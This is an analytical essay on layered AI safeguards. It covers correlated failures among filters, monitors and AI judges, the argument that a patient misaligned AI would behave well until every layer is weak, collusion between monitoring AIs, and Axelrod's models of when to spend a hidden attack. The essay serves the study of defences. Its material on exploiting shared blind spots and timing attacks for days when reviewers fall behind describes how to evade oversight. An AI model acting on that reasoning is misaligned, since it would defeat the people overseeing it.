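The independence of layers still matters against an intelligent adversary, because the adversary needs a separate trick to weaken each unrelated layer, and each trick may expose it. When layers share a weakness, one action can weaken them all.

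### One strong layer or many weak ones

If a clever adversary can weaken most layers, the defender might do better to put all its effort into one layer that the adversary can't weaken. OscarD favours this when the adversary is capable enough. His example is a state that attacks computers through "zero-day" flaws, which the defender doesn't yet know about. Consumer-grade firewalls, antivirus programs and access controls won't keep out such an attacker, even if the defender uses many of them and sets them all up properly.

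If the developer multiplies the average miss rates of the three layers that weaken together, the stack looks 44 times better than a single layer that misses 1% of acts every day. At a random moment, the stack is only about twice as good. Against an adversary that waits for a bad day, the single layer is about 22 times better.

A commenter on OscarD's essay, zeshen, objects that safety engineers don't see this as a choice between many leaky barriers and one sound one. They add a second barrier because even one they believe to be excellent may have holes. OscarD replies that resources are limited, so a defender often has to choose between strengthening a few layers and building more of them. I think zeshen is right that a defender should want a second barrier, and OscarD is right that limited resources often force a choice, but making that choice requires knowing what resources each barrier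 would take.

A layer that strong may not exist. Dung and Mai reject what they call the "unitary model", the hope of making AI safe with one extremely dependable technique. They argue that catastrophic risks call for more reliability than any single technique is likely to offer, and that every technique depends on people who make mistakes and devices that break. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) similarly predicts that no single brilliant idea will solve the problem and that safety will need several layers of defence, before and after a system's release.

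OscarD accepts much of this. He would far rather have one strong, easily checked argument that a superintelligent AI is aligned than many vaguer ones. But he admits that such arguments are hard to find, and that an argument for a very low risk may contain a mistake nobody has noticed.

That possibility can easily matter more than the layer's official miss rate. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the strong layer has a hidden flaw that the adversary knows about and can use to get straight through. The layer's effective miss rate then rises from 1% to about 6%. This is still much lower than the three weak layers' combined 21.6%, and the strong layer remains better until the chance of a hidden flaw reaches about 21%. If the defender can also keep the weak layers, and they don't share the flaw, the adversary's chance of getting through on a bad day falls from about 6% to 1.3%.

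RAND warns against building a fortress, meaning formidable defences that never change, because one breach exposes everything behind the wall. It prefers a variety of measures that defenders can adjust and redeploy as attackers find the weak points. This conflicts with OscarD's advice only if the single strong layer is hard to change. A layer whose strength rests on a proof may well be hard to change, since each alteration means checking the proof again.

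OscarD also worries that researchers may avoid the daunting problem of making a superintelligent AI want what its developers intend, and instead build many smaller layers of defence, which are easier to finish. He thinks someone eventually has to solve that problem, though weaker AIs might be able to help.

### What a clean record shows

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want the world to stop trying to build superintelligent AI, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that an AI's record of behaving well for years and never trying to get past a safeguard is little evidence of how it will behave once it could succeed at killing everyone if it tried. They call the period from that point on "After". In the earlier period, "Before", the AI is too weak to kill everyone or to resist changes to its goals. Developers can test their methods only in the first period, but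 the methods have to work in the second.

*A Closer Look at Before and After*, an online supplement to the book, compares this to testing whether a co-worker called Bob would make a safe dictator by first making him the mock dictator of a town. Bob knows the townspeople are watching and can still throw him out, so his restraint there shows very little about what he would do with an army.

Developers could try to fool an AI into thinking that it has a real chance to take over. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI that falls for this is less capable than the one that matters, and that being told about a weapon is different from having built one and understood it in detail. Developers could also try to predict an AI's behavior from its internal states, but the prediction would depend on a theory of how its thinking changes as it becomes more capable, which nobody could test in advance. Yudkowsky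 and Soares see the same drawback in having several superintelligent AIs police one another, because that arrangement also has to work the first time.

If no opening has occurred, a clean record can make an impulsive AI very unlikely, but it doesn't reduce the chance of a more dangerous AI that waits for one. Suppose a developer is initially 90% confident that its AI is aligned. It sees a 5% chance that the AI is impulsive and misbehaves visibly on 1% of days, and a 5% chance that it is patient and misbehaves only at an opening. After 300 clean days without an opening, the chance that the AI is impulsive has fallen to about 0.3%, while the chance that it is patient has risen slightly, to 5.2%.

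The argument applies to a stack of safeguards even if no AI is close to taking over the world. On a day when all the layers are weak, an AI has an option it didn't have the day before, and its earlier behaviour took place without that option.

In an exchange in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* about how far this reasoning goes, one alignment researcher argues that Bob's promotion will not happen in a single step. AIs will do the work of an intern, then a junior employee, then a manager, and successive versions will have more power and more chances to do harm. If they had bad motives, people would see larger and larger failures along the way. If humanity still failed, it would have "had many shots and missed them all", rather than having missed its only shot.

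Another participant replies that developers can learn from every failure they see and improve their monitoring each time, but they will only find out whether it catches the last kind of failure once an AI can take over. They can't repeat that test if it goes badly. A third points out that a change of setting doesn't always matter, since a machine built in America usually works in Australia. The periods before and after an AI can take over differ, but someone still has to show that the difference would change the AI's behaviour.

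The argument depends on whether a misaligned AI would take small opportunities when they came up. The researcher thinks an AI could stay hidden until the decisive moment only if it cared about nothing except taking over and was content for a later version to do it. If most misaligned AIs want other things too, or want them soon, some will act early and give people a warning. This seems a good reason to expect warnings from AIs in general, but a weaker reason for confidence about any particular AI, because a misaligned AI that was waiting would also have a clean record.

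### Controlling what an AI wants

If barriers are sometimes weak, a developer could rely on the AI's motives instead. Joe Carlsmith distinguishes control, which secures good outcomes by influencing which options an AI has, from alignment, which does so by influencing which of those options it is motivated to pursue. Filters, monitors and sandboxes mainly restrict options. An AI with safe motivations would not exploit a weakness in them even if it noticed one.

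Good motives in an AI have one large advantage over a barrier, which is that they limit the total risk however many openings appear. An adversary with unlimited time eventually gets through any stack whose layers sometimes all fail at once, but an AI that really doesn't want to get through won't use any of those openings. If there is a 5% chance that an AI has bad motives, the total risk from its own choices is at most 5%.

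Controlling the AI's motives would add a fourth layer to the three in the bad-day example. If those motives don't depend on the opportunity to attack, they act like the steady fourth layer and lower the risk of a successful attack on a given bad day to 1.1%. The motives of Bostrom's AI do depend on opportunity, because it sincerely tries to please its makers only until it discovers a better way to reach its goal. If the chance of bad motives is 5% when an AI has no way through the other layers and 60% once it sees one, motives act like the fourth layer with the shared weakness. They then fail at the same time as the other layers, and the risk is 13%.

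Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, takes this difficulty to be the central one and calls it "generalization without room for mistakes". Developers want an AI to turn down catastrophic options, but they can't safely offer it such options to see what it does. He proposes four steps:

1. Make sure that the AI follows instructions in situations where it couldn't successfully go rogue.
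2. Make sure that it isn't faking this good behaviour.
3. Study how its behaviour carries over from one safe situation to another, until there is good reason to trust it in the dangerous situations it will actually meet.
4. Give it instructions that rule out going rogue.

Carlsmith thinks the first three steps are very difficult and will need significant scientific progress. The second matters most against a patient adversary. Developers can collect enormous amounts of ordinary evidence by watching how an AI behaves in safe situations, unless the AI is trying to mislead them, in which case more such evidence may not help.

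Carlsmith is more hopeful than Yudkowsky and Soares about making the leap from safe situations to dangerous ones. Engineers, for example, landed people on the moon at the first attempt. In his own Bob example, Bob is his best friend, and Carlsmith is quite confident that Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, though Bob has never had one. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because confidence in a friend draws on long experience of how people behave when they do have such chances, and nobody has comparable experience with advanced AI.

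Barriers also make the problem of motives easier. An AI only has to behave well in the dangerous situations it actually meets, and a good stack reduces their number. Carlsmith, in *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, adds that barriers can be useful without closing every route. An AI goes rogue when its best rogue option looks better to it than its best cooperative one, so making a rogue attempt less likely to succeed can change its decision. Developers can also make cooperation more attractive. Unlike a monitor, a reward for cooperation needn't become weaker when staff are away, although the rogue option could still look better if the other safeguards are weak enough that day.

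Carlsmith expects barriers to be most useful for AIs that are not yet superintelligent. A superintelligent AI might use strategies that people couldn't anticipate and wouldn't recognise as they happened. To stop these, defenders would need help from something with superhuman abilities. Carlsmith thinks oversight could still play an important part if defenders could build up that help from people and AIs they already had reason to trust. If they had to use AIs they didn't trust, those AIs might secretly cooperate with the one they were supposed to watch, and several apparently separate layers could fail together.

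## Do safeguards fail at the same time?

Safeguards can fail together without colluding. Two filters from companies that have never been in contact may both miss a harmful act because it is hard for any filter to recognise. Software engineers have studied this problem since the 1980s, when some hoped to make critical programs safer by having several teams each write a version of the same program. *Redundancy and Diversity in Security* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2004) applies the mathematics from that work to layered security.

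### The missing term

Suppose a stack has two layers that face many possible attacks. For each attack *x*, let *a*(*x*) be the chance that the first layer misses it and *b*(*x*) the chance that the second does. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of two intrusion detectors, programs that look for signs of a break-in on a network. The first detector might miss one attack 1% of the time and another 50% of the time.

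Let *A* be the average of *a*(*x*) over all attacks, with common attacks counting for more than rare ones, and let *B* be the same average for the second layer. These are the layers' ordinary miss rates. Suppose too that nothing connects the layers directly, so that for any given attack a miss by one makes a miss by the other neither more nor less likely. Both layers then miss attack *x* with probability *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*), and

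joint miss rate = average of *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*)

The usual argument for stacking uses *A* × *B* instead, which is the product of two averages and not the average of a product. To find the difference, take the distance of each layer's miss rate from its own average and multiply the two distances:

(*a*(*x*) − *A*) × (*b*(*x*) − *B*) = *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*) − *A* × *b*(*x*) − *B* × *a*(*x*) + *A* × *B*

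Now average both sides over all attacks. Each of the two middle terms on the right becomes −*A* × *B*, so the right-hand side becomes the joint miss rate minus *A* × *B*. Statisticians call the average of the left-hand side the covariance. Therefore

joint miss rate = *A* × *B* + covariance

The covariance is positive when the attacks one layer often misses tend to be the ones the other often misses too. Multiplying the miss rates then underestimates how often both layers miss. If each layer tends to catch what the other misses, the covariance is negative and the stack does better than independence would predict.

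The covariance can be positive even when neither layer affects the other. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. If some attacks are harder to stop than others, and harder for both layers, the covariance cannot be negative. It is zero only in special cases, such as when one layer is equally good against every attack, like the steady fourth layer in the bad-day example.

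The circumstances of an attack can also be part of *x*. Littlewood and Strigini suggest treating an attack under heavy network traffic as a different type from the same attack under light traffic, because a detector may do worse when it is busy. Layers that are all weak on the same days therefore have positive covariance for the same reason as layers that are all weak against the same trick.

A defender therefore can't choose a good pair of layers by ranking each layer individually, which supports Dung and Mai's advice to look for layers whose failures are unrelated.

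### Three ways to make layers differ

Littlewood and Strigini distinguish three approaches to keeping the covariance low:

- **Separation** keeps the layers away from shared causes of failure, for example by giving them different power supplies or by stopping the teams that build them from talking to each other. Independence is the best result it can aim for. Even that is unlikely, since the layers still face the same attacks.
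- **Forced diversity** makes the layers work in different ways. A manager might require two teams to solve the same problem with different algorithms, in the hope that what is hard for one method is easy for the other. This can in theory push the covariance below zero.
- **Tailored diversity** uses knowledge of where each layer is weak. A designer who knows that one component becomes unreliable in the heat can pair it with one that copes well with heat. In a security stack, it means making each layer especially strong against the threats most likely to get past the others.

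The same arrangement can provide much diversity against one threat and none against another. Littlewood and Strigini discuss the 13 root servers that help computers find addresses on the internet. The service was meant to keep running as long as one server survived. A fire at one site would not affect the other 12. An attacker who had to guess a separate password for each server would need about 13 times the effort. But if all the servers ran software with the same hidden flaw, then even if they were far apart, breaking into all 13 would take hardly more work than breaking into one.

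Ghanem makes a similar point about AI systems that check each other's work. Verification standards have long treated a different team or company as a sign of independence. But two AI models from different companies may have learned from much the same public text, or one may be derived from the other. They may also use the same tools or check against the same faulty specification. Ghanem expects human reviewers to lose independence too if they see the AI's verdict before forming their own, but nobody has yet tested this hypothesis in the form Ghanem proposes.

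### Programs written apart that failed together

Knight and Leveson ran the best-known test of separation with students at two American universities, and reported it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Multi-version programming means running several programs that do the same job and taking the majority's answer. It should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

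Knight and Leveson had 27 students each write a program from the same specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. They told the students not to discuss the work with one another. Each program had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment, and they then ran it on a million more.

Six of the programs never failed, and each of the others gave correct results on more than 99% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at those rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, ten times as many, and on two of those tests eight programs failed at once.

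In some pairs, one program failed almost every test that the other failed. A program from the University of Virginia failed 323 of a million tests, and one from the University of California at Irvine failed all 323 of those among its 936 failures. If the two had failed independently, they would have been expected to share 0.3 failures.

The students made the same mistakes because they found the same parts of the problem difficult, not because they had copied from each other. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle at one of them is 180 degrees, as well as when it is 0. About half of the faults appeared in at least two programs. Experience did not help much, since the most experienced programmer of such systems made several mistakes that others also made.

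Knight and Leveson said only that multiple versions may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Some supporters of the method still attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of misreporting it. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later analyzed the faults and concluded that minor differences in how the programmers worked would not reduce shared failures much. This suggests that weak forms of separation add little protection.

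Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They gave the original specification to five coding agents, using various models and three programming languages, and 48 of the programs passed the entry test. If the programs had failed independently, at least two would have been expected to fail on the same test 115 times, but this happened 429 times. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty programs from different agents, both programs failed on exactly the same tests. The agents' most common mistake was again in geometry.

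Taking the majority answer from three programs still cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful. However, one very poor program accounted for 10,469 failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173. Much of the improvement therefore came from outvoting a single bad program. Voting did far less to prevent failures from the shared mistake, which caused the worst groups of three to fail 419 tests.

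Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*. Voting among five AI-written programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, less than half the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. The choice of models mattered much more than the choice of programming language or the wording of the instructions.

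### When the adversary chooses the attack

In all these experiments the tests arrived at random. The covariance formula makes a similar assumption, because it weights each attack by how common it is. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the mix of attacks is "under the control of attackers". An adversary that can choose its method will use the attack for which *a*(*x*) × *b*(*x*) is largest, so the averages no longer matter.

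Suppose there are three equally common types of attack and two layers, each of which misses 10% of attacks on average. Both layers might miss 1% of each of the first two types and 28% of the third. Or one layer could miss 28% of the second type and the other 28% of the third, with each missing 1% of the remaining types. For comparison, the table also includes two layers that miss 10% of every type.

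| | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Random attack | Chosen attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both weak on the same type | 0.01% | 0.01% | 7.84% | 2.62% | 7.84% |
| Weak on different types | 0.01% | 0.28% | 0.28% | 0.19% | 0.28% |
| No weak type | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

Multiplying the average miss rates gives 1% in all three cases. Against random attacks, the stack whose weak spots overlap misses about 14 times as many attacks as the one whose weak spots don't. Against an adversary that chooses when to act, it misses 28 times as many. The gap is larger because this adversary always uses the shared weak spot, while random attacks hit it only a third of the time.

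This answers part of the sceptics' objection. OscarD's capable adversary probes every layer and aims at the weakest point of each, but a single act has to get past all of them. If the layers are weak against different types of attack, an act that exploits one layer's weakness is a type the other layer is good at stopping. The chooser in the table does worse against two layers with different weak spots than against two layers with no weak spot.

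The comparison holds even if the layers don't fail independently within each type. Littlewood and Strigini note that the joint miss rate for a type can't exceed the lower of the two layers' miss rates for it. If the layers' misses overlap as much as possible within each type, an adversary that chooses a type gets through 1% of the time when the weak spots differ and 28% of the time when they coincide.

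An adversary might still invent a fourth type of attack that both layers handle badly, or find acts within a type that are much harder to catch than the rest. A defender who has measured only an average miss rate can't tell which row of the table describes the stack. Littlewood and Strigini therefore want measurements for each type of attack and for different operating conditions.

The figures would be the same if the three columns stood for kinds of day instead of kinds of attack. A patient adversary would then choose a column by waiting for that kind of day.

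### AI models make the same mistakes

Many of the safeguards around an AI system are AI models, so it matters whether different models tend to be wrong about the same things. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked wrong answers at random.

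Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. But the more accurate two models were, the more similar their mistakes were, even when the models came from different companies and had different designs. If a developer replaces every AI layer with a better model, each layer may therefore miss less, but a larger share of what it misses may also get past the other layers.

More recent studies have found that models' errors also overlap strongly in quite different tasks. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of models from three companies had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they move together perfectly. Among human forecasters, the correlation is usually 0.1 to 0.3. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a legal question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of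 the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If *k* judges have an average correlation of *r* between their errors, they are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

independent judges. Kohli asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, no number of similar judges could be worth more than 1/0.39, or about 2.6.

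These results are less bad for stacking than they sound, because Kohli and the Colombian study both tested majority votes. A majority vote needs several models to be right, whereas a stack needs only one layer to object. A vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of the legal questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, but all 15 were wrong on only 1.6% of them. On the first of Kohli's three sets of questions, the best judge was wrong 28% of the time and all nine were wrong 5% of the time.

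Combining even strongly correlated models can help, provided the defender can tolerate the false alarms that come from letting any one of them block an act. But it helps far less than multiplying their error rates would suggest. If Kohli's nine judges had been independent, we would expect them all to be wrong on fewer than one question in a thousand, but they were all wrong on 51.

### Rules and AI judges

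Answering questions about sentences or the law differs from guarding an AI system. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested five actual safeguards for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. Each safeguard inspects the agent's proposed actions before they happen. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in the action's text, and the other four were AI models acting as judges. Yang ran all five on 560 actions that a safeguard should block.

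Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of the actions. If their misses had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4% on their own, more than either judge. Yet only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of those judges, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Replacing one judge with a less accurate layer of a different kind cut the joint miss rate to a quarter.

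To compare stacks, Yang counts equivalent independent layers. The count answers the question of how many independent layers, all equally good, would produce the joint miss rate that the real stack had. Let *g* be the typical miss rate of the stack's layers, calculated as a geometric mean (for two layers, the square root of the product of their miss rates). Since *n* independent layers with miss rate *g* have a joint miss rate of *g* to the power *n*, the count is

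*n* = log(joint miss rate) / log(*g*)

For the two judges, *g* is 10.5% and the joint miss rate is 5.2%, so *n* is about 1.3, which means the second judge added about a third of an independent layer. For the rules and the judge, *n* is about 2.1. Two layers with equal miss rates that always failed together would have an *n* of exactly 1. If their miss rates differ, the lowest possible *n* is somewhat above 1, so an *n* of 1.3 can overstate how independent the layers are.

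The safeguards could allow an action, block it, or refer it to a human. Yang reports every result twice, once counting referrals as catches and once as misses.

| Stack | Actual layers | Equivalent layers if referrals count as catches | Equivalent layers if referrals count as misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges from the same company | 2 | 1.2 to 1.3 | 1.2 to 1.3 |
| Two judges from different companies | 2 | 1.4 to 1.6 | 1.3 to 1.4 |
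| Four judges | 4 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| Rules and one judge | 2 | 1.8 to 2.1 | 1.9 to 2.1 |
| Rules and four judges | 5 | 2.3 | 2.8 |

Using judges from different companies helped very little. The small advantage in the table comes from one judge for which Yang had poor records, and it largely disappeared with a judge from a third company. Pairs that included this third company's judge had counts of about 1.3 when referrals were treated as misses. This fits what Kim and colleagues found about models in general. Adding a layer that works differently seems to help much more than adding one from a different company.

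Five of Yang's conclusions depend on whether referrals to a human count as catches or misses. One judge referred 47 of the 560 actions. If those count as catches, it missed only 1.4% of the actions and was easily the most accurate judge. If they count as misses, it missed 9.8% and its accuracy was ordinary. Yang bases the choice on whether a human reviewer exists, but against a patient adversary it also matters whether the reviewer is keeping up when the adversary acts. A company's reviewers may handle referrals promptly on most days but fall behind on a few, and the adversary would act on one of those days.

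Yang's results also show that a layer's accuracy on its own is a poor measure of what it adds to a stack. Extra rules for cloud computing cut the rule layer's misses by 20%, counting referrals as misses. But they caught nothing that any group of three judges had let through, because the judges already caught the same actions.

Independence isn't enough to make a layer useful. The standard rules missed 53% of actions from an area they were not written for. Even if a layer like that is fully independent, it still lets through about half of what the other layers miss.

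Two of the 560 actions, or one in 280, got past all five safeguards. Multiplying the five miss rates, with referrals counted as catches, gives a predicted rate of about one in 280,000. The observed rate is rough because it depends on only two actions, but the predicted rate is clearly far too low. Most of the error comes from multiplying the judges' miss rates as if they were independent.

The evidence that rules and judges fail independently is weaker than the close match between 1.3% and 1.4% makes it seem. It rests on seven cases that both missed, and Yang concludes only that the data showed no detectable link between their failures. On another research team's collection of actions, where every safeguard missed most cases, the misses of the rules and the judges were only about halfway from complete overlap to independence.

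Yang tested the safeguards without an adversary that adapted to them, and the figures are averages over a fixed set of actions. Yang warns that a count near 2 does not protect a developer against an attack aimed at the actions that every layer misses. Fixed rules give the same answer each time, and an AI judge often does, so an adversary that already knows of an action both layers miss will probably succeed, even though the joint miss rate is 1.3%. That rate measures how rare such actions were in the test set, which gives the developer some idea of how hard they might be to find. It can't show whether the layers weaken together at particular times, so checking for that requires a different kind of test.

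### Shared flaws or hard cases?

When two safeguards fail together, they may share a flaw, or the case may just have been hard. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) examined this for seven safeguards against misuse of a language model, with an adversary that adapted to each safeguard separately. One safeguard stopped almost everything. Among the other six, the correlation between failures ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the 15 pairs. At first, these correlations look like strong evidence of shared flaws.

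But Alotaibi and Ahmed also compared repeated runs against the same model without safeguards, and found an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards had a correlation clearly above that. Some harmful requests were easier to get past the model than others, with or without safeguards, and controlling for this removed 71% of the association between the safeguards. Yang did a similar calculation for the AI judges and found that difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of their excess joint failures, depending on the measure used.

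The adversary prepared a separate attempt against each safeguard, so the correlations show which harmful aims it could achieve against both safeguards in a pair, not whether the same act would have beaten both. They come from one set of safeguards, one model and one adversary, and could be quite different elsewhere.

Two layers may miss the same act because they share a flaw or because the act is hard to catch. The difference doesn't matter to the adversary, but it affects how the defender should respond. If the layers share a flaw, replacing one with a different design should help. If the act is hard to catch, a new design may miss it too, and the defender needs a layer built specifically for hard cases, which Littlewood and Strigini call tailored diversity.

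### Training methods with the same weaknesses

The developer's attempts to give an AI good motives can also fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai check seven alignment techniques against seven conditions under which a technique might fail. The conditions include sudden jumps in AI ability, collusion between AI systems, and cases where checking a piece of work is no easier than doing it. They reasoned about each technique rather than running experiments.

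Three of the techniques are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train their models. One trains a model on human ratings of its answers, another uses ratings from an AI that follows written principles, and the third has a weaker supervisor train a stronger model. Dung and Mai find that all three are vulnerable to the same five conditions, and differ only in that the second and third are also vulnerable to collusion between AI systems. Stacking all three might therefore protect little better than using one.

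Other combinations look more promising. In debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge and expose each other's errors. In representation engineering, researchers find the patterns inside a model that correspond to ideas such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them. According to Dung and Mai, the only one of the seven weaknesses that these two techniques share is that an AI may apply its training to new situations in a dangerous way. Six of the seven techniques have that weakness.

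Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and the ratings are rough. For one technique, in which a human breaks large tasks into smaller ones for weaker AIs, they list no weakness to deception or collusion in their table but write in the text that it may be prone to both. A shared weakness also means only that two techniques might fail under the same condition.

One of the seven conditions is that an AI starts scheming early in its training. This condition matters especially here because a scheming AI can wait for a good time to act. Dung and Mai's table marks four techniques as vulnerable to it: the three cheap ones and representation engineering. A developer who relied on those four could be well protected against ordinary mistakes in training, yet all four might fail against an AI that was waiting for its chance. Debate is one of the few techniques that Dung and Mai expect to work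 against early scheming, but as of 2025 they knew of no highly capable general-purpose system that used it.

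## Does waiting pay the adversary?

The waiting-time formula gives the chance that an adversary gets an opening before it loses its means of attack, assuming the adversary waits for one. Whether it should wait depends on what it could gain by acting today.

### Saving a surprise

Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied when a government should use a means of surprising an opponent, such as a spy, a broken code or a new weapon. Using it usually risks revealing it, so the government has to decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important.

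Axelrod draws on Britain's double agents in the Second World War, German spies who kept sending reports to Germany after coming under British control. A false report could mislead the Germans, but if they realized it was false, they would stop believing the agent. A lie about a minor matter could therefore ruin the Allies' chance to deceive Hitler about where they would land on D-Day. Waiting was also risky, because the Germans might discover the double agent in the meantime.

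Broken codes raise the same problem. Axelrod mentions that historians disagree about the German air raid on Coventry. One claims that the British made no use of what they had learned from German messages, to avoid revealing that they could read them. Two others reject this.

A dice game shows how to weigh the two risks. After each roll, the player can either stop and collect or roll again. Axelrod's figures match a game in which each roll costs $3.50 and stopping pays $3 for every spot showing on the die.

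| Lowest roll the player accepts | Average number of rolls | Average net winnings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | $7.00 |
| 2 | 1.2 | $7.80 |
| 3 | 1.5 | $8.25 |
| 4 | 2 | $8.00 |
| 5 | 3 | $6.00 |
| 6 | 6 | −$3.00 |

It pays to turn down a one or a two. But a player who holds out for a six needs six rolls on average, which cost $21, and then collects only $18. The best policy is to stop at the first roll that reaches a set threshold. Axelrod proved that a policy of this form is best for the kind of model in the article.

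### Stakes, persistence and stealth

*Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) applies the same idea to attacks on computers. The attacker has a resource, meaning any way to exploit a weakness in a particular target, such as a software flaw that the target doesn't know about, or an insider. Each year the attacker decides whether to use it.

The decision depends on four things:

- The stakes are how much the attacker would gain by using the resource this year. The attacker knows the current stakes and how often each level occurs, but not what next year will bring. In the main example, the stakes are equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 or 6.
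- Persistence, *q*, is again the chance that an unused resource survives, now from one year to the next.
- Stealth, *S*, is the chance that the resource will still work next year if the attacker does use it now.
- The discount rate, *w*, is what a gain next year is worth compared with the same gain today. Axelrod and Iliev set it at 0.9.

The attacker uses the resource whenever the stakes reach a threshold. Let *a* be the chance that they reach it in a given year, and *G* the average stakes in the years when they do. With a threshold of 5, for example, *a* is one third and *G* is 5.5.

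Let *V* be the value of having the resource. With chance *a*, the attacker uses it, gains *G* on average, and has a chance *S* of still having it next year. Otherwise the attacker gains nothing this year and has a chance *q* of still having it. Therefore

*V* = *a* × (*G* + *wSV*) + (1 − *a*) × *wqV*

and solving for *V* gives

*V* = *aG* / (1 − *wq* + *aw*(*q* − *S*))

With persistence at 0.8, stealth at 0.4 and a threshold of 3, *a* is two thirds and *G* is 4.5, so *V* is 3/0.52, or 5.77. The attacker calculates *V* this way for all six thresholds and picks the one with the highest *V*.

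Axelrod and Iliev first vary persistence, keeping stealth at half of it:

| Persistence | Best threshold | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 3.66 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 4.27 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 4.87 |
| 0.8 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 1.0 | 4 | 7.69 |

They then vary stealth, keeping persistence at 0.8:

| Stealth | Best threshold | Value of the resource |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 4.29 |
| 0.4 | 3 | 5.77 |
| 0.6 | 2 | 7.75 |
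| 0.8 | 1 | 12.50 |

Persistence and stealth both help an attacker, but they have opposite effects on timing. High persistence makes it worth waiting for higher stakes, while high stealth makes it worth acting even when the stakes are low.

The reason becomes clearer from the attacker's choice in a single year. If the stakes are *s*, using the resource is worth *s* + *wSV*, and saving it is worth *wqV*. The attacker should therefore use it when

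*s* ≥ *w* × (*q* − *S*) × *V*

The right-hand side is the future value that the attacker expects to lose by using the resource now. When stealth equals persistence, using the resource doesn't make losing it more likely, so the attacker uses it at any stakes. When persistence is very low, the attacker will probably lose the resource even without using it, so waiting preserves little future value. With persistence at 1 and stealth at 0.5, the expected loss is 0.9 × 0.5 × 7.69, or about 3.5, so the attacker waits for stakes of at least 4.

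The best time to act also depends on how much the stakes vary. A thief who sells stolen card numbers gains about the same every week, so he should use a resource as early and as often as possible. In international conflict, a few events matter far more than the rest. If the six levels of stakes are worth 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, an attacker with persistence of 0.8 and stealth of 0.4 should wait for the fourth level instead of the third.

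### Stuxnet and the model's critics

Axelrod and Iliev's best-known case is Stuxnet, a computer worm that temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the 5,000 centrifuges at Iran's Natanz uranium enrichment plant. They judge that its persistence was low because it relied on four undisclosed software flaws. Its stealth was good because it sped up some of the centrifuges in short bursts that damaged them without destroying them, hid the changes from the control panel, and escaped detection for 17 months. The stakes were high because a delay was worth most before Iran could build a nuclear weapon. Axelrod and Iliev's model predicts that an attacker in this position would act as soon as possible, and they write that this is apparently what happened.

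Their claim about persistence is doubtful, though. To help estimate it, they report that people independently rediscovered only 3–5% of several hundred flaws in the Chrome and Firefox browsers over three years. If each of Stuxnet's four flaws had a 5% chance of rediscovery over three years, the chance that all four would remain unknown for a year would be about 93%. Stuxnet's flaws may have been easier to find than those in browsers, but the prediction doesn't depend much on this because the worm was so hard to detect. With persistence at 0.93 and stealth at 0.8, the best threshold is still only 2.

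Axelrod and Iliev also fit the model to two other computer intrusions and to one case of economic pressure, which they think was mistimed. In September 2010 Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China controlled 97% of world exports of rare earths, which electronics makers need, and it stopped exporting them. Japan released the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere, so China couldn't use the same threat again. The threat had high persistence and very low stealth, and in the model China should have saved it for a more important dispute.

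These cases illustrate the model more than they test it, because Axelrod and Iliev can adjust so many quantities after the event that almost any timing fits. If an attacker acts early with poor stealth, they can infer that the stakes seemed high. If the stakes seem low as well, they can suggest that the attacker expected low persistence.

Paulson and Griffin make a similar complaint in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*. They find the stakes in Axelrod and Iliev's model too vaguely defined to measure, and note that in a polarised political climate every situation seems to have high stakes. They also object that the model leaves out losses, such as the diplomatic harm to the United States from the discovery that Angela Merkel's phone had been hacked. Axelrod and Iliev say that such losses belong in the estimate of gains, but their equation has no separate term for them. Paulson and Griffin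 also argue that tomorrow's stakes should depend on today's instead of being drawn independently.

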